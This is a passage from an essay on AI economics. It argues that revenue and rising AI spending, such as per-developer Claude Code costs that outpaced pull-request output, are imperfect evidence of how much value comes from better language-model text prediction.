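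Revenue counts only use that people pay for, but it also depends on price. If customers had tripled their token use after the Opus price cut, their spending would have stayed the same. Spending can also grow faster than output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold, so each one cost more than ten times as much in AI fees.

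Willison inferred that Anthropic and OpenAI had found products people badly wanted. His evidence was rumours of Anthropic's first profitable quarter and stories of companies surprised by their AI bills. Customers who keep paying after such a surprise are better evidence of usefulness than people who try a free chatbot once. But they are paying for a base model, its post-training and the software around it as one product, so their bills don't show how much of its value came from better text prediction.
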